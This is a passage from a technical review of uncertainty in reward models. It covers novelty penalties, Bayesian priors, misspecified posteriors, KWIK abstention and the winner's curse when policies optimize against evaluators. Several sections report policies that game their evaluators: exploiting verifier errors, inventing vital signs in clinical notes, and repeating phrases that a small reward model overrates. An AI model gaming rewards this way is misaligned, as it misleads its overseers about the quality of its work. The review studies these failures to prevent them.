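Like inverse reward design, a novelty penalty discourages unfamiliar outcomes whether they are good, such as a pot of gold, or bad, such as lava. In best-of-N selection this may do little harm, because every response comes from the same language model and the typical ones are often adequate. It could do much more harm when good answers are rare. If only 3% of responses to a hard problem are correct, a typical response is wrong, and a novel one may be the only correct solution. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method for penalizing all unfamiliar responses equally. Their own penalty uses the reward model's features, but it doesn't distinguish novel features that improve a response from those that make it worse.

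An input can be familiar to the predictor and still be bad. Yu and colleagues trained their predictor on the language model's own responses as a substitute for the reward model's training data. If the language model often writes answers that exploit the reward model, the predictor will learn to match the features of those answers, and the penalty on them will disappear. In the terrain example, a predictor trained on everything the robot drives past would treat lava as familiar, even if nobody had rated it. The predictor should therefore learn only from inputs that people have judged, or from inputs very similar to them.

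A deeper problem is how to represent the states. Liu, Lin and colleagues assume a suitable measure of distance between inputs, but their theory does not supply one. With a poor measure, as in a Gaussian process with a single lengthscale, a change in the one feature that identifies lava may be tiny compared with the ordinary differences between states. A learned representation can magnify the important differences, which probably explains why Yu and colleagues' method worked better than random targets. But the reward model learned which differences matter from data that contained no lava. General pretraining may help, because a network that has seen pictures of volcanoes can represent lava before anyone has rated it.

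Even a perfect novelty score would not determine how cautious to be. A Gaussian process expresses uncertainty in units of reward, so subtracting two standard deviations has a definite meaning. To subtract a distance in feature space, someone must first choose the weight λ that converts it into reward. Yu and colleagues rescale both reward and distance by their spread on typical responses, but that spread doesn't show how bad an atypical response could be. In the color example, the robot avoids lava at λ = 0.6 but drives into it at λ = 0.2, and ratings of grass and dirt can't determine which value is right. If the robot can ask a person, it needs only a novelty threshold for asking, and the person's answer can distinguish lava from gold.

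## What the prior and the candidate rewards decide where there are no data

A novelty score needs a threshold or weight that ratings of familiar terrain can't determine. Bayesian methods have a similar gap, but it is harder to see because they always produce an error bar. Where there are no data, that error bar depends on the prior and on which reward functions the learner can consider. Researchers disagree about whether a learner should fall back on its prior there, and about what it should do if none of its candidate rewards is right.

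### Random weights on inputs that were always zero

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, set out to explain why Bayesian neural networks can do surprisingly badly on corrupted images. They sampled the networks' weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the average prediction of the sampled networks was over 5% more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single network.

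Handwritten digits show the cause most simply. The pixels in the corners of these images are always black, which the computer stores as zero. A first-layer weight w attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on how well the network fits the training labels. If w is independent of the other weights under the prior, then

```
P(w, others | data)  ∝  P(w) · P(others) · P(data | others)
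```

and the posterior of w is simply its prior. When noise lights up a corner pixel in a test image, each sampled network multiplies the pixel by a random number and passes the result on to the next layer. The single network mostly ignores the pixel, because weight decay has pushed the unused weight to about zero.

The same is true of any weighted combination of inputs that is constant across the training data. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to the digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The noise badly hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the single network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied most.

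Ensembles of ordinary networks avoid the problem because no member's predictions depend on the unused inputs. On foggy or brightened digits, one kind of Bayesian neural network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. But because all ten members ignore the unused inputs, disagreement among them can't reveal uncertainty about what those inputs mean.

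### Why a cautious robot needs those random weights

Inverse reward design kept the robot in Lavaland out of the lava by the same mechanism, because the distribution over the reward weight for lava stayed at its prior. Izmailov and colleagues judged networks by the accuracy of their average prediction, but a cautious robot also uses the spread of the predictions.

A single hidden unit shows both effects. Suppose the reward is max(0, 1 + b·z), where z is an input that was zero in training and b is its weight. The 1 comes from familiar inputs and is determined exactly by the data. The prior on b is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

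| Input z | Single network, b = 0 | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.87 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 2.08 | −2.40 |

The mean rises with z because the unit cuts off negative values but not positive ones. A robot that maximizes expected reward would therefore seek out large values of an input that nobody has evaluated. If the unit fed into the reward with a negative sign, the robot would avoid them, again without evidence. A robot that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean avoids them here. The single network does not distinguish the three states.

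In a linear reward model, b·z averages to zero, so an unseen feature affects only the spread of the predictions and not their average. Izmailov and colleagues note that for linear and Gaussian process regression, the Bayesian average equals the prediction from the most probable parameters. With a neural network, an engineer could take the reward estimate from a single trained network and use the posterior samples only for the spread. This would remove the bias toward large z while keeping the caution that the spread provides.

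Izmailov and colleagues chose to change the prior. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the covariance

αS + εI,

where S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the training inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the sampled networks nearly ignore that direction, as an ordinary network does. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. It improved accuracy on most of the corrupted images and made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles, though a single network still did better on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

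This prior would remove a cautious agent's protection against unseen states. Suppose the indicator learner from the terrain example has a constant term in its reward, centered features, and many ratings split equally between grass and dirt. Its best estimate for lava is then the average of the grass and dirt rewards, −0.05. With independent weights of variance 1, the standard deviation for lava is 1.22, so lava scores −2.50 after subtracting two standard deviations. With the EmpCov prior and ε = 0.0001, the standard deviation is 0.012 and lava scores −0.07. The robot would then drive over lava to avoid grass, which scores −0.2.

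Both priors fit the ratings of grass and dirt equally well, so the ratings can't determine which is better. That depends on whether a change in the unused input changes what people want. A bright speck in the corner of an image doesn't turn a 3 into an 8, but a new heat sensor reading may well mean that the ground is dangerous. An engineer who knows which inputs matter can give camera noise a narrow prior and the heat sensor a wide one. If the engineer doesn't know, the wide prior seems better for a robot that can stop and ask, since an unnecessary question usually does less harm than driving into lava.

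Neither prior helps the color learner. The colors of grass, dirt and lava all lie on one line, and the training data vary along that line, so lava doesn't activate any unused direction.

### Generalizing without losing the warning

The conflict extends beyond unused inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) argues that good generalization can conflict with high uncertainty away from the data, because a learner generalizes by ruling out functions that would otherwise disagree there. It compares two Gaussian process priors on data from a periodic function. Outside the training range, a squared-exponential kernel gives poor predictions with high uncertainty, while a periodic kernel gives good predictions with low uncertainty.

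Suppose a household robot learns when people like it to vacuum. They rate every hour from Monday to Friday, and the engineer uses a kernel with a period p of one day:

k(t, t′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(t − t′)/p) / ℓ²).

Under the periodic kernel, two times exactly a day apart have a correlation of 1, whatever the lengthscale ℓ. Friday's rating for 8 a.m. therefore determines the estimate for 8 a.m. on Saturday, when people may still be asleep. A squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of two hours would make the robot unsure about Saturday, but after four days of ratings the robot would have been just as unsure about Friday. The periodic kernel is better on four of the five weekdays, but on Saturday it leaves the robot confident in an estimate that may be wrong.

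A neural network's prior over weights implies a prior over functions, but that function prior is much harder to inspect than a kernel. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) emphasizes that the choice of weight prior strongly affects the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Even accepting a default Gaussian prior means making an assumption about unseen states.

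A more recent proposal lets the prior depend on the state in question. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025), the prior on the parameters θ is

p(θ | x*, x₁, …, x_N),

where x₁ to x_N are the training inputs and x* is the new one. The learner can then use a narrow prior for inputs like the training data and a wide one for others, which an ordinary prior can't do because the engineer fixes it before the new input arrives. That could give accurate predictions on familiar terrain and still leave the robot unsure about lava.

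Under this approach, the posterior on θ changes with the input, so a robot planning a route would, oddly, use different posteriors on the same reward parameters to compare dirt with lava. Someone also has to decide which differences between x* and the training inputs should widen the prior. Choosing a distance for novelty scores raises the same problem.

### When every candidate reward is wrong

A wide prior helps only if some of the reward functions it covers are approximately right. The color learner's prior covered every linear function of color, but the true reward wasn't one of them. Izmailov and colleagues distinguish this failure, which occurs when the posterior narrows, from the problem they study with unused inputs, which occurs because part of the posterior doesn't narrow.

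Statisticians have known since the 1960s where a misspecified posterior goes. It concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution P and a candidate's prediction Q, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) · log(P(outcome)/Q(outcome)).

The divergence is how much higher the log probability of an observation is, on average, under the truth than under the candidate. The log posterior odds of the candidate with the smallest divergence against any other candidate grow at a steady average rate, so the odds grow exponentially.

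Suppose 70% of people prefer dirt to grass, and everybody hates lava. The learner has two candidate rewards, which start out equally probable:

| Candidate | Predicted share preferring dirt | Lava | KL divergence from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Good | 0.022 |
| B | 90% | Bad | 0.154 |

A and B are both wrong about dirt, but only B is right about lava. On average, each vote adds 0.132 to the log odds of A over B. If exactly 70% of the voters choose dirt, the probability of A is 79% after 10 votes, 99.9% after 50 and 99.9998% after 100. The learner becomes almost certain that lava is good because A fits the votes about dirt slightly better than B does.

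Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior may never settle on one candidate if several tie for the best fit. Suppose people split evenly between dirt and grass, and the two candidates predict 40% and 60% for dirt. Each vote for dirt multiplies the odds of the 60% candidate by 1.5, and each vote for grass divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 votes, the two counts typically differ by about 100, and a difference of 12 is enough for 99% certainty. The learner then has about a 91% chance of being more than 99% sure of one wrong candidate, and as voting continues it will eventually switch to the other.

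The width of the posterior is unreliable too. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that, under regularity conditions, a misspecified posterior becomes Gaussian around the KL-closest parameter, but generally with the wrong variance. In their example, a learner estimates a mean and assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is really 3, the learner's 95% interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time, however much data it has. If the noise is smaller than assumed, the interval is too wide.

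A richer model doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters, including nonparametric regression, where the posterior still concentrates near the closest functions that the prior allows. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, contrasts this with a badly chosen prior in a model with finitely many parameters. The influence of that prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't correct a wrong model.

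The divergence also counts only the kinds of states that people have rated. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, minimizing it amounts to ordinary least squares on the training data. Add a fourth terrain to the color example, clay, which is 25% red and 75% green and has a true reward of +0.1. The color learner fits a straight line through the rewards as redness increases. Its estimate for lava then depends on which terrains people rated, in equal numbers:

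| Terrains rated | Estimate for lava after unlimited ratings |
|---|---|
| Grass and clay | +1.00 |
| Grass, clay and dirt | +0.45 |
| Grass and dirt | +0.40 |
| Clay and dirt | +0.10 |

In every row, the error bar for lava shrinks to zero, even though none of the four training sets contains lava. The learner would be certain of a different reward for lava with each training set.

One response is to make decisions more cautious without changing the posterior. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) proposes a decision rule that separates uncertainty about which model is right, the decision-maker's attitude toward that uncertainty, and the fear that every model is wrong, which is represented by a parameter ε. The caution that comes from ε can persist after the posterior has concentrated, while caution based on posterior variance can't. But someone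 has to choose ε, as with the weight on a novelty score.

### Detecting a poor fit

In the row with three terrains, no line fits the ratings exactly. The best line is too high by 0.05 for grass and dirt and too low by 0.1 for clay, so a learner could in principle notice that the linear model is missing something.

The discrepancy would be easy to miss. If the learner estimated the noise variance from its own errors, the estimate would rise only from 1 to 1.005. A more sensitive test compares the average for clay with the midpoint between the averages for grass and dirt, but it would take about 270 ratings of each terrain for the discrepancy to reach two standard errors. In the other three rows the line fits the averages exactly, so no test on the ratings could find a problem.

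Bobu and colleagues saw both situations when they had a robot estimate β, the apparent reliability of the human, together with the reward weights. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the motion and the cup's distances from the table and a laptop. When people were asked to protect the laptop, the robot estimated a high β with the right weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it estimated a low β under every weight vector.

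Then the researchers repeated the task with the person in a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop when choosing their path, and the robot's confidence was low again when all 12 demonstrations were combined.

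The robot made the color learner's mistake with real people. Distance from the laptop substituted for distance from the body, as redness did for whatever makes lava bad. The robot recovered only because some demonstrations separated the two distances. If everyone had avoided both the laptop and the body, further demonstrations would have made the robot more confident, and the error would have appeared only when somebody moved the laptop.

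The check can also raise false alarms. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance over the whole path, so the best path by that measure went straight down and then along the tabletop. Single demonstrations therefore looked unreliable even though the robot had the right feature. All 12 together were enough to identify that feature.

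In a further study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. The less likely it was that the robot's features could explain a push, the less the robot learned from that push. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, this led to significantly lower regret than learning fully from every push, but there was no significant difference when it had the feature. Bobu and colleagues stress that the robot doesn't learn the behavior the person wanted. If β is zero, the posterior over the weights equals the prior, so a robot that detects a misfit is left with the beliefs it started with.

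### Abstaining whenever hypotheses disagree

A hypothesis that the data have not ruled out can have such a low posterior probability that it barely affects the estimate. A stricter rule is to answer only if all the remaining hypotheses give nearly the same answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) develops this rule into a framework called KWIK.

In each round, the environment presents an input, and the learner must either predict its value or reply "I don't know". If any prediction is off by more than ε, the whole run fails. If the learner declines to predict, it sees the true value, possibly with noise. A KWIK algorithm must keep the probability of a failed run below δ and the total number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed bound.

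The KWIK guarantee holds even if the environment chooses the inputs adversarially, so it is much stronger than the guarantee of conformal prediction, which requires new inputs to be exchangeable with old ones. A KWIK learner must predict the reward of lava accurately or ask about it, even if lava first appears after a million patches of grass.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that looks for the lowest-cost path through a network. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is their weighted sum. The true weights are (1, 2, 0), but the agent doesn't know them. It first tries the middle path and observes that an edge with features (1, 1, 1) has a cost of 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) has a cost of 1. An ordinary regression might produce weights of (1, 1, 1), which fit these observations perfectly. The agent would then estimate a cost of 14 for the top path and 13 for the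 middle one, and would take the middle path forever, although the true cost of the top path is 12.

A KWIK learner works out which costs the observations determine. An edge with features (0,1,1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, because its feature vector is the difference between the two the agent has seen. No linear combination of those two gives (0,0,1), so the agent doesn't know that edge's cost and has a reason to investigate. With exact observations, each "I don't know" leads to an observation that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so a linear learner with d features answers "I don't know" at most d times.

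The number of questions depends heavily on the set of hypotheses:

| Hypotheses | Questions |
|---|---|
| N functions, exact answers | At most N − 1 |
| Linear in d features, exact answers | At most d |
| Linear in d features, noisy answers | At most about d³/ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms |
| "All of these conditions must hold", with n possible conditions | May need about 2^(n/2) |

With the 50 raw observations from Lavaland, a linear learner would need at most 50 exact answers. If the answers are noisy and ε = 0.1, the bound is on the order of a billion answers. This is a worst-case limit, but it suggests how many answers a guarantee against any error could require when people answer inconsistently.

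The last row shows the effect of forbidding errors. Suppose a state is acceptable only if certain conditions all hold, and the learner must find out which of n possible conditions matter. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "unacceptable" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most n + 1 times. For n = 50, that is at most 51 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to ask about 34 million questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners between these extremes, which may make some mistakes in order to ask fewer questions. This trade suits a robot if misjudging a state leads to a short detour, but not if it leads to driving into lava.

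### When the correct hypothesis is missing

The KWIK guarantee assumes that the true function is among the hypotheses. The indicator learner outputs "I don't know" for lava because no combination of grass and dirt reproduces lava's features. The color learner outputs +0.4 for lava without asking, because every surviving hypothesis predicts that value. Li and colleagues specify that the limit on questions should hold even if the true function is outside the hypothesis set, so a misspecified learner still stops asking, although its answers need not be accurate.

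Noisy evidence can also eliminate the hypothesis that would have led the learner to ask a useful question. In the voting example, a KWIK method that compares squared prediction errors would eventually drop candidate B, whose predictions about dirt are worse. Only A would remain, so the learner would report that lava is good.

Combining several hypothesis sets gives some protection. Li and colleagues' union algorithm runs one learner for each set and makes a query if any learner is uncertain or if two of them disagree. It removes learners whose predictions turn out to be wrong. Suppose it combines the color learner with the indicator learner and gets exact answers. It queries grass, then dirt. When lava appears, the color learner predicts +0.4 but the indicator learner is uncertain, so the algorithm queries again, and the answer eliminates the color learner. This takes three queries, and the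 guaranteed maximum is six. The protection requires few queries, but it works only if the engineer included a learner that can distinguish lava.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the broader goal inductive ambiguity identification, meaning that a system should detect when its training data leave the right answer open and ask a person only when necessary. They retell a parable about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in the photographs were in sunshine and all the American ones were under clouds, so the network learned to recognize the weather. A system with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would ask for help when it was first shown an American tank in the sun.

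Taylor and colleagues consider KWIK promising for this purpose but see two obstacles. In 2016, efficient algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis sets, such as small finite ones or linear functions of a few features, and the true function had to be in the set. An "agnostic" version that tolerates some misspecification already existed, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues would like a learner to flag patterns that none of its hypotheses can model.

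They also suggest a weaker assumption, which MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states precisely. Let Q be the system's prior over functions and P an unknown better prior. The prior Q contains a "grain of truth" if, for every function f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

The system doesn't need to identify which part of its prior is good. Summing this inequality over all the functions that fit a dataset shows that Q gives the data at least 1/k of the probability that P does. The system's total log loss over any number of observations therefore exceeds that of a system using P by at most log k. The talk reported early results suggesting that a learner could do well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic behavior in at least some settings, such as supervised learning from a stream of examples.

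A limit on total loss still allows one disastrous error, so a cautious robot would have to use the inequality directly. Before the robot has any data, the probability of a disaster under P is at most k times its probability under Q. If k is 1,000 and people accept a risk of one in a thousand, the robot must ask before crossing unfamiliar ground unless its own estimate of the risk is below one in a million. If P allows rewards that aren't linear in color, the color learner's prior has no grain of truth, because no finite k satisfies the inequality. Even for a better prior, an engineer can't calculate k without knowing P.

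## Whether uncertainty estimates hold when a policy seeks high reward

Most of the tests described so far checked uncertainty on inputs that researchers had picked in advance, such as photographs of house numbers or clothing. A system that uses a reward model meets different inputs because it searches for the ones with the highest scores, which include overrated inputs as well as good ones. An uncertainty estimate can therefore be reliable on random novel inputs and still fail on the ones the system chooses.

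### Choosing the highest score selects for overestimates

Suppose a reward model scores N responses with errors e₁ to e_N, each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For any positive λ,

```
exp(λ·E[max e])  ≤  E[exp(λ·max e)]  ≤  sum of E[exp(λ·e_i)]  =  N·exp(λ²σ²/2)
```

Taking logarithms, dividing by λ and choosing the best λ, which is √(2 ln N)/σ, gives

E[max e] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

At N = 512, the upper bound is about 3.5σ, and the actual value for independent errors is about 3.0σ. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to bound how much an ensemble overrates the response it selects, with σ describing the error of the members' average.

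Going from 512 responses to 262,144 raises the limit by only 41%, so extra sampling does little additional harm when errors have a fixed size. The danger is greater when errors are larger for unfamiliar responses. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 99% that are familiar and 3 for the 1% that are not. The highest-scoring of 512 random responses is then unfamiliar about 79% of the time.

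Usually, responses also differ in quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overestimate for the highest-scoring of N candidates as (1 − h²)·s·m, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and m is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. If true rewards and errors both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 512 responses has an expected score of 4.30 but an expected true reward of 2.15. It is still better than the average response, but half of the apparent gain is error.

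A Bayesian learner with the right prior avoids this. It would halve every score here, and its estimate for the chosen response would be right on average. The posterior already takes all the scores into account, so finding out which one is highest adds no information. The table compares this learner with two others that overestimate how much true rewards vary:

| Assumed standard deviation of true rewards | Estimate for the best of 512 (truth: 2.15) | 95% interval contains the truth, random response | 95% interval contains the truth, best of 512 |
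|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2.15 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 3.44 | 97% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 4.30 | 95% | 40% |

An engineer who tested the intervals on random responses could hardly tell the three learners apart. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in online experiments. Selection biases ordinary estimates upward and invalidates the usual confidence intervals. Bayesian estimates can do better, but they are sensitive to the prior.

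The overestimate can be much larger when the model has the wrong shape, as the color learner's does. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a linear model that is accurate and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatment levels. Optimizing the model's predictions selects the highest level, where the true outcome is zero. The line is badly wrong in that range, which random assignment seldom tests.

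### Training can reach what sampling misses

Best-of-N can choose only responses that the original language model is reasonably likely to write, but training can make very rare responses common. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) treat training as multiplying the probability of each output by exp(κ·reward) and rescaling, where κ is the optimization pressure. Suppose κ = 10 and all outputs get the same score, except that one in a million uses a trick that earns 2 points more. Best-of-512 has a 0.05% chance of drawing an output with the trick. Training multiplies the odds of the trick by exp(20), or nearly 500 million, so 99.8% of the new policy's outputs use it.

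They also prove a limit on how much a policy loses by training on a reward model r instead of the true reward h:

loss ≤ (κ/2) · C · Var(h − r).

The variance is over the outputs that people labeled. C is the largest factor by which training on r, h or a mixture of the two could make an output more common than it was among the labeled ones. If the trick in the example is really worth no more than other outputs, the variance is 0.000004 and the reward model looks almost perfect, but C is nearly a million.

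In one experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and another model scored the notes for completeness. Before training, 1.6% of the notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers used eight labeled notes from the original model to improve the scoring instructions, then trained the small model on the new scores, and the share rose to 19.8%. When they instead drew the eight notes from a distribution weighted toward outputs that training might favor, the share after training was 1.0%. A stronger language model labeled the notes in place of physicians.

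Other tests from the fall of 2026 show how quickly training can exploit a fixed evaluator. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a policy trained for 20 rounds on 320 responses in total. The share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so training only had to amplify a known fault. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found a more abrupt change in legal reasoning models, where the policy switched to strategic abstention. Such a switch could take a policy into a kind of state that the reward data never covered.

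Guarantees for uncertainty estimates need conditions on which states the policy visits. The regret bound in Afrin and Shihab's *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) assumes that the uncertainty estimate covers the error in every state the policy can reach. They extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay calibrated given everything the search has tried. They note that this condition can fail when a policy keeps training against the evaluators.

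### RewardUQ: calibration on fixed comparisons

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares four methods on the same measures: an ensemble of 20 small networks, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head. Each method gives every response a reward interval, which is the estimated reward plus or minus a multiple of the estimate's uncertainty.

A comparison counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and the confident-false rate is the share that are confident and wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right. It is confident about 40 of those, but also about 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its confident-true rate (CT) is 40% and its confident-false rate (CF) is 5%. The researchers rank models by

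CT/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF/((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where a is the accuracy. This model scores 0.34.

These rates depend on how wide the intervals are. The researchers used two standard deviations on each side for the small-network ensemble and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. If a posterior is Gaussian and accurate, an interval that narrow contains the truth 38% of the time.

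The researchers also check the intervals' calibration. From each pair of intervals, they compute an upper limit on the probability that people prefer one response to the other. They group the comparisons by this limit and record an error wherever people's actual preference rate exceeds the group's average limit. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) is the average excess. Very wide intervals get a perfect score of 0, so the measure is useful only alongside the confident-true rate. The EBCE can also stay low despite a failure on rare inputs, because limits that were as wrong as possible on 1% of the comparisons would add at most 0.01 to it.

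The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and learned from three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. On RewardBench, a standard test set, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was mostly below 0.10, and the EBCE was mostly below 0.04. The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings but ranked below the small-network ensemble on one dataset.

Model size and the starting model mattered most. The small-network ensemble and the Bayesian head both keep the language model frozen, and both did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. When the small-network ensemble started from a general language model, its EBCE also rose sharply at 32 billion parameters.

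RewardBench comes from a different source than the training data and covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, so some of its comparisons may be unfamiliar to the models. However, *RewardUQ* doesn't measure how far any response lies from the training data, and it averages its results over the four categories. The researchers also deliberately left out policies trained against the reward models, so that they could assess the uncertainty estimates separately from the details of reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore like the random-response column in the table above, where even the learners with the wrong priors looked well calibrated. Hahami and colleagues warn that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty, and this has to be true of the responses that a policy chooses.

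### Two tests in which a penalty helped

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace approximation over LoRA weights under strong selection. They generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, then selected among them with a 70-million-parameter reward model. Another reward model, with 7 billion parameters, had labeled the training comparisons and graded the selected responses.

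Without a penalty, the grades eventually fell as N grew. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance gave better results, and the variance may have worked slightly better. Adding the penalty to an ensemble also improved on the ensemble alone. The penalties on the chosen responses grew with N, so selection favored uncertain responses, and the method detected at least some of them.

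However, the reward model had trained on pairs of responses from the same language model that wrote the 12,500 candidates, so the experiment tested rare examples of a familiar kind of response. Yang and colleagues also describe a policy that, after long reinforcement learning on a small reward model, wrote text that endlessly repeated phrases about ensuring quality and integrity. The small reward model scored this text 7.1, and the large one scored it −0.9. The original language model would almost never write such text, so best-of-N is unlikely to test it. The paper's conclusion extends its claim to reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-N.

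A more recent test favors Gaussian processes. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (November 2026) compared choosing actions by the posterior mean μ with choosing them by μ − 0.75σ. The penalty reduced how often the policy picked an action that the data covered poorly, from 49.17% to 23.21% of decisions where this problem was worst and from 2.02% to 0.10% where it was mildest. The penalized rule also earned more reward at all five sample sizes, though its advantage shrank from 0.053 to 0.004 as the mean rule picked the poorly covered action less often. This shows that a penalty can help when the posterior is reasonable and coverage is thin, but it doesn't show what happens with a kind of action that is absent from the data.

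### Pessimism's Paradox

Developers often keep a policy close to its starting model during an initial stage of training on fixed data, partly to reduce later reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox*, from June 2026, claims that this can make later reward hacking worse.

The researchers trained a language model with 14 billion parameters by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. A coefficient β sets how strongly DPO holds the policy to its starting model, and they used values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. Each of the three policies then trained on school math problems, with the mean score of three reward models as its reward. These reward models had 1.7 billion parameters each. The researchers tracked the policy's accuracy and computed

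```
gap  =  score now / (|initial score| + ε)  −  accuracy now / (initial accuracy + ε)
```

Damage, measured as the sum of the positive gaps over the training run, was 31.1 for the least conservative policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

This measure makes the result very hard to interpret. If a policy gets no answers right at the first evaluation, the formula divides its later accuracy by the constant ε, which is about 0.00000012. The least conservative policy's gap reached −3 million, which is what an increase in accuracy from zero to about 36% would produce. Under the paper's formula, a negative gap means that accuracy grew proportionally more than the score, but the paper interprets it as a sign that the reward models overestimate performance. The damage total counts only positive gaps, so it ignores steps with negative gaps.

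The experiment also had only one run for each β. Three numbers fall in a predicted order by chance one time in six, so the ordering can't justify the paper's claim of p < 0.05. The second-stage penalty for departing from the starting model increased with β too, so the policies differed in both stages. The evidence doesn't support the paper's explanation that conservative training reduces the variety of a policy's output. The measured variety was nearly the same for all three policies, and the proof in the appendix implies that it should rise with β rather than fall.

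The main reason to doubt the result is therefore the measure, rather than the small number of models or their modest size, because a larger experiment with the same measure would be just as hard to interpret. The policy also maximized the mean score with no penalty for disagreement, so the experiment can't show whether pessimism about reward would have helped. The general concern is still reasonable, because keeping a policy near its starting model doesn't make the reward model accurate there. A fair test would report accuracy directly, repeat each run several times and use the same second-stage penalty for every policy.

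### An experiment that would separate the positions

A more decisive test would withhold whole kinds of state from the reward data and then raise the optimization pressure in steps. Some of the withheld kinds should have high true reward, because otherwise a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

The withheld kinds should also include some with a property that never varied in training, like lava with its own indicator, and some that are new mixtures of familiar properties, like lava in the color example. A posterior over the weights of known features will probably stay uncertain about the new property but not about the mixture. A novelty score might flag both, but it will probably also steer the robot away from good unfamiliar states. Ensembles will probably do well where their members' errors are independent and badly where every member has learned the same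 shortcut, such as the preference for very short summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

Researchers could run each method on two sets of features, one that clearly distinguishes the withheld kinds of states and one learned only from the reward data. If every method worked on the first set and failed on the second, the features would matter more than the choice between ensembles, Gaussian processes and novelty scores.

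To vary how strongly the policy is optimized, researchers could start with best-of-N. By a standard formula that Yang and colleagues use, its KL divergence from the original policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. This bound is 1.2 at N = 8, 3.2 at N = 64, 5.2 at N = 512 and 7.3 at N = 4,096. Researchers could then train policies to the same KL divergences and to higher ones, such as 20, which best-of-N would need more than a billion samples to reach. If a method worked under best-of-N but failed under training at the same KL divergence, the type of optimization would matter as well as the amount.

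At each step, they would record:

- **Interval coverage.** This is how often the intervals contain the true reward of the states the policy chose, reported separately for each withheld kind. When coverage is near 90%, about 225 chosen states give a standard error of 2 percentage points. A cautious policy may never choose some kinds, so researchers should also test random examples of each.
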